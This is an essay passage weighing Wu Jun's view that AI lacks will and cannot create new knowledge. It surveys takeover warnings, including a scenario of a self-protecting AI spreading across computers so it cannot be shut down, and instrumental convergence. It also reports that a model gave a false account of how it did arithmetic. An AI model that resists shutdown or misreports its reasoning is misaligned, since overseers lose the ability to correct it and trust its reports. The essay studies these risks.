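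Warnings about an AI takeover have appeared in China as well as the West, and Wu's reassurance is not a typically Chinese view. One of the more direct answers to the argument that AI has no will is Gu (2016), *奇点降临* ("The singularity arrives"), a response to AlphaGo's victory. It was published seven years before Wu's livestream in 科技导报, a journal of the China Association for Science and Technology. Gu Xianfeng is a computer scientist at Stony Brook University in New York who was also a visiting professor at Tsinghua, where Wu studied.

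Gu noted that many people see no danger in AI because it has no self and no free will. He proposed judging whether a system has a self by whether it acts to protect itself and resist harm. A virus passes this test although it is little more than genetic code, and a computer virus passes a simple version of it by copying itself wherever it can. Gu also disagreed with the suggestion that people could always shut an AI down. He argued that no government can delete Bitcoin, because its records sit on computers all over the world. An AlphaGo that spread in the same way would be just as hard to remove.

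Gu stretches the word "self" to cover viruses, when he could have just pointed out that they do a great deal of harm without one. His scenario also needs a person to put the virus into AlphaGo, and he wonders whether this would be a wicked scientist, a terrorist group or a company like Google or Baidu. Someone who thinks all the danger comes from people could accept this scenario. Instrumental convergence is more worrying because nobody has to add self-protection on purpose.

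A year later, the same journal published a survey of opinion, *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Is AI a threat to humanity? Opinion is polarised"), in which Zhu (2017) named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as the firmest alarmists. Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua thought that machines were still far from matching human intelligence, and Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called AI a new kind of tool. John Cioffi, an American engineer known as the father of DSL broadband, also told an internet conference in China not to exaggerate the threat.

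Other Western sceptics have come close to the argument about will. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, so a machine that never had to evolve has no reason to share it. That is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to be ambitious by nature, but it does not answer Omohundro, whose robot needs only a game to finish. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, did respond to Omohundro in a 2018 blog post, and the title, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, strongly suggests that it rejects his argument.

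Prominent Chinese scientists have joined the warnings. In March 2024, several of them met Western colleagues in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and helped draft a statement on red lines for AI. One forbids AI systems to unduly increase their own power and influence, whatever the reason. According to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), the participants included Xue Lan, who advises the Chinese government on technology, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Zhang, like Wu, worked in Silicon Valley and for a large Chinese technology company before he went into venture capital. He has suggested spending 10% or 15% of AI research money on safety because the technology might lead to human extinction.

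Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, gave a similar warning at the World Peace Forum there in July 2026. According to a report on 华侨网, he said that AI could still replace people and drive them to extinction, since nobody had yet found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. Zeng also wants AI to be a tool, but he thinks people have to make sure it is one, whereas Wu says it already is. The same month, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to a headline on 中国军网, the Chinese military's news site. A government can want that for many reasons, so the statement does not show that he expects a takeover.

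Wu Hequan (邬贺铨), an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Engineering whose surname is a different character from Wu Jun's, offers a useful comparison. In an interview in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), he described large models as essentially language models that use statistics to produce the most probable output, without real understanding of the physical world. This is close to Wu Jun's view, but Wu Hequan also warned that agents built on these models may exceed their authority and act without human approval. He recommended strictly limiting what an agent may do, recording everything it does and extending trust gradually, starting with low-risk tasks. Users could also have an agent propose a plan and leave the final decision to a person. His worries are about security, privacy and who is responsible for mistakes, and he does not predict a takeover.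 But he saw no need to settle whether an agent has a will before deciding that people should be able to stop it.

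## Whether a statistical machine is limited in what it can do

Wu claims that ChatGPT learns from the statistics of text and can therefore only rearrange what people have already written. The first part is true, but the second does not follow from it. If the second part were true, a takeover would be much less likely, because a machine that could never work out anything new would struggle to outwit people who can.

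### From prediction to computation

Addition is the simplest example. A table of counts could store the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. But there are about 80 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than anyone has written down, so nearly every such sum a model is given will be new to it, and it can predict the answer reliably only by adding.

Training pushes a model in that direction. In the first stage, the training program gives the model a penalty for each word it has to predict:

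penalty = −log₂ P(the word that actually came next)

A model that can predict only that the next character is a digit gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, for a penalty of about 3.3 per digit. A model that adds correctly gives the right digit a probability close to 1, so its penalty is almost zero. The program adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty, and these adjustments push the network towards arrangements that do addition, even though no programmer wrote addition into it.

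Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the same point in March 2023 using the example of a detective novel. On the last page the detective names the murderer, and a model that has to predict that name will do best if it can follow the clues.

The argument has a gap, because a model may learn a shortcut instead. It could do fairly well at guessing the culprit in detective novels by always naming the least suspicious guest. So the argument removes one reason to think that a statistical machine must be limited, but it doesn't show how any particular model gets its answers.

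We also can't tell whether a model is limited from the fact that it produces one word at a time. As 李 points out in *简明的ChatGPT原理介绍* ("A concise introduction to ChatGPT"), a novelist also writes one character at a time, and a programmer presses one key at a time. Wu's poem program was indeed simple, but that was because its table was simple. dbaplus Community blurs the difference between the two programs by describing ChatGPT itself as working from groups of two or three words. 21CTO describes that method only for the poem program, which is surely the correct version, since ChatGPT takes thousands of earlier words into account.

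### A rhyme chosen in advance

Wu's program could have used a list of rhyming characters, but it would not have needed the list until the end of a line. Anthropic expected its own model, Claude, to work in much the same way, writing each line word by word without much forethought. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial version, and found that it often chose the rhyme before writing the line.

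A neural network is hard to read directly because each artificial neuron takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network that imitates the model using 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers used the substitute to form hypotheses about how the model had reached an answer. They tested these by turning the relevant features up or down in the original model and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

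In their main example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, the line ended in "jaguar".

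The researchers could also plant a word of their own. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the planted word 70% of the time, usually in a sensible sentence. One couplet about moonlight originally ended with a "peaceful night". When they planted "rabbit", the model wrote instead that the moon lit the path of a lone white rabbit. In the carrot couplet, they tried the same kind of change at different words, and it worked only at the line break.

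Claude still wrote these lines by choosing each word from a list of probabilities, so Wu's formula describes its output. But the probability of an early word such as "like" depended partly on a word the model had not yet written, and a table of neighbouring characters cannot produce that kind of dependence.

Another experiment in the paper bears more directly on whether the model only rearranges text. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced its features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. A program that only shuffled Chinese characters could not have used features taken from English.

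In the other experiment, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the answer and separately working out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The feature for that last step was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. The model had apparently memorised the addition table for single digits, as children do, and also used it on text that contained no explicit addition problem.

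The same experiment also supports Wu a little. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used. Its explanation seems to have come from how people write about arithmetic.

These results come from one model, made by the researchers' own employer. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems, and could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or their method had failed to detect the planning. The planned rhymes are enough to show that a model trained to predict the next word can plan ahead. But they don't show that it can discover anything new, so Wu's claim about new knowledge needs a different test.

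### New knowledge

Wu's claim was a reasonable description of ChatGPT in early 2023. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger was also unimpressed by early attempts to use ChatGPT in physics, because its clever-sounding answers did not hold up under scrutiny. He and his colleagues have since reached a new result with a more powerful version. But Programmer DD states Wu's conclusion more broadly, as the claim that large language models cannot replace genuine knowledge creation, and that claim is harder to defend now.

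The best test is a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the modern account of the forces inside the atom. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published the theory in 1954, although it seemed to predict a charged particle with no mass, which does not exist. 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) quotes Yang, aged 96, on why they published it anyway. He said that it was very beautiful and that field theory did not yet have an exact mathematical description, so it might one day solve the problem. Physicists used the theory for decades without a proof that its quantum version made mathematical sense in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had written such a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

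A valid proof can still prove the wrong thing, so five outside experts checked what OpenAI's formal theorem stated. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish the result. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also complain that it does not properly credit the earlier work it builds on. The proof answers half of a famous prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it remained open in late November.

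Wu could reply that the model recombined known mathematics, and the complaint about credit gives him some support. But human mathematicians also build on earlier proofs. If recombination can produce a theorem that experts had sought for decades, we can no longer infer what a machine cannot do from the fact that it recombines existing work.

A second proof is harder to use against Wu. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved another prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They proved that a three-dimensional flow can develop, in finite time, a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours, starting on 28 August, while Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the start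 date as 1 September.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and his collaborators had put drafts of their unpublished research into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying that OpenAI employees told him the model did not look up user data, but that he got no answer when he asked about training. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used the drafts and is not accusing anyone. If it did, some of the ideas in the proof may have come from people who had not yet published them, much as Wu would expect, though the proof would still be correct.

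Checking helps to explain how a statistical machine can get this far. Suppose that only one in a thousand of a model's attempts at a problem succeeds, and that a computer can recognise a success. With 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

If answers can be checked, the model can solve a problem even when nearly all its attempts are wrong. Reinforcement learning uses the same checks to make successful attempts more common. This works best in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It works less well for history or business strategy, and it doesn't help at all if the model has no chance of finding the answer, just as Wu's poem program has no chance of proving a theorem however long it runs.

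### Revolution and profit

According to Programmer DD, Wu called ChatGPT an extension of existing language models rather than a revolutionary breakthrough. ChatGPT did grow out of earlier models, but a series of extensions can still add up to something new. 李 lists OpenAI's models from 2018 to 2020, which kept much the same design while growing from 117 million parameters to 175 billion. The largest could pick up a task from a few examples in the user's message, with no further training. Researchers disagree about how suddenly such abilities appear, but knowing that the next model would be a bigger version of the last was clearly a poor guide to what it would do.

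One sign of how much the extension mattered is how quickly people took it up. Ruchir Sharma (2026), the chairman of Rockefeller International, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that by many measures AI has spread faster and more widely than any innovation since the Industrial Revolution. Steam and electricity had to wait decades for railways and power grids, whereas AI reached screens around the world almost overnight. But a very useful tool could also spread that way, and Wu called ChatGPT a tool.

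Wu's forecast that the profits would go mainly to sellers of computing has proved more accurate than his other two claims. The leading laboratories spend much of their revenue on chips and data centres. Sharma argues that technology giants invest in AI companies, which then use the money to buy the giants' services, and that this inflates sales.

Investors in Chinese model makers have done well too, at least on paper. 字母榜's *AI开始挤泡沫* (2026) reports that the market value of Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong in January, passed HK$1 trillion in June, and that MiniMax's came close to HK$420 billion in March. Both share prices had fallen by July. Wu was right that computing would be the safest thing to sell, but he seems to have underestimated how much investors would pay for model makers.

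### What current models still do badly

Models can now produce proofs faster than experts can judge them. In November, the committee on Yang–Mills theory released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked every item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew of. Douglas and colleagues say that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but that it is harder to determine whether it proves what its makers announced. That still took experts, which fits Wu's view that researchers had little to worry about.

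Models can also be unreliable on ordinary questions. Lindsey and colleagues mention that models in medical use are sensitive to the format of a prompt, so the same symptoms set out differently may get a different answer. A doctor cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to see what went wrong, because it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer, as it did with the addition.

Even occasional mistakes matter in long jobs. Suppose a model gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes. It will complete 10 steps without an error about 74% of the time, and 100 steps only about 5%. People make mistakes too, but they do better than this, as do models that check their work.

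It is unclear whether these weaknesses come from statistical learning. People also change their answers when someone rewords a question, and they often misdescribe how they reached a conclusion. If a weakness followed from the statistical method, it should persist in every model that uses that method. Some weaknesses may persist in this way, but nobody has yet shown which.

### Wu's forecast of a bubble

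Wu reportedly said at CES in January 2026 that the AI industry was immature and that a bubble might burst by 2028. The original interview is hard to trace, so his exact words and reasons are uncertain. The reported forecast is about companies and investors, and does not indicate a change in his view of what the machines can do. One listener said that his Hainan lecture in July covered the limits of large models, which suggests that his view had not changed. The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs came later, and he is not known to have discussed them.

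A bubble is a price that future profits will not justify, and it can form around a technology that works. Suppose investors value a company at $100 billion because they expect it to earn $10 billion a year. Three rivals then build equally good models, and competition cuts the company's profit to $2 billion. At the same ratio of price to profit, the company is now worth $20 billion. Its investors have lost 80% of their money even though its model is as capable as before.

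Britain's railway mania of the 1840s went much like this. Havenlon Labs (2026), in *AI时代，重看历史上的那些泡沫* ("Looking again at history's bubbles in the age of AI"), recounts that many railway companies failed and their investors lost heavily, while the network kept growing. Sharma also thinks AI is both a real technology and a bubble. He expects rising long-term interest rates to burst the bubble and most of the world's roughly 70,000 AI start-ups to face a brutal shake-out. A few survivors would then keep developing the technology.

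If models stopped improving, investors might give up on them. A crash would leave laboratories with less to spend on computing power, which Wu credits for much of the models' progress. A crash by 2028 could therefore delay more capable systems, perhaps by years, but it would not make existing ones less capable.
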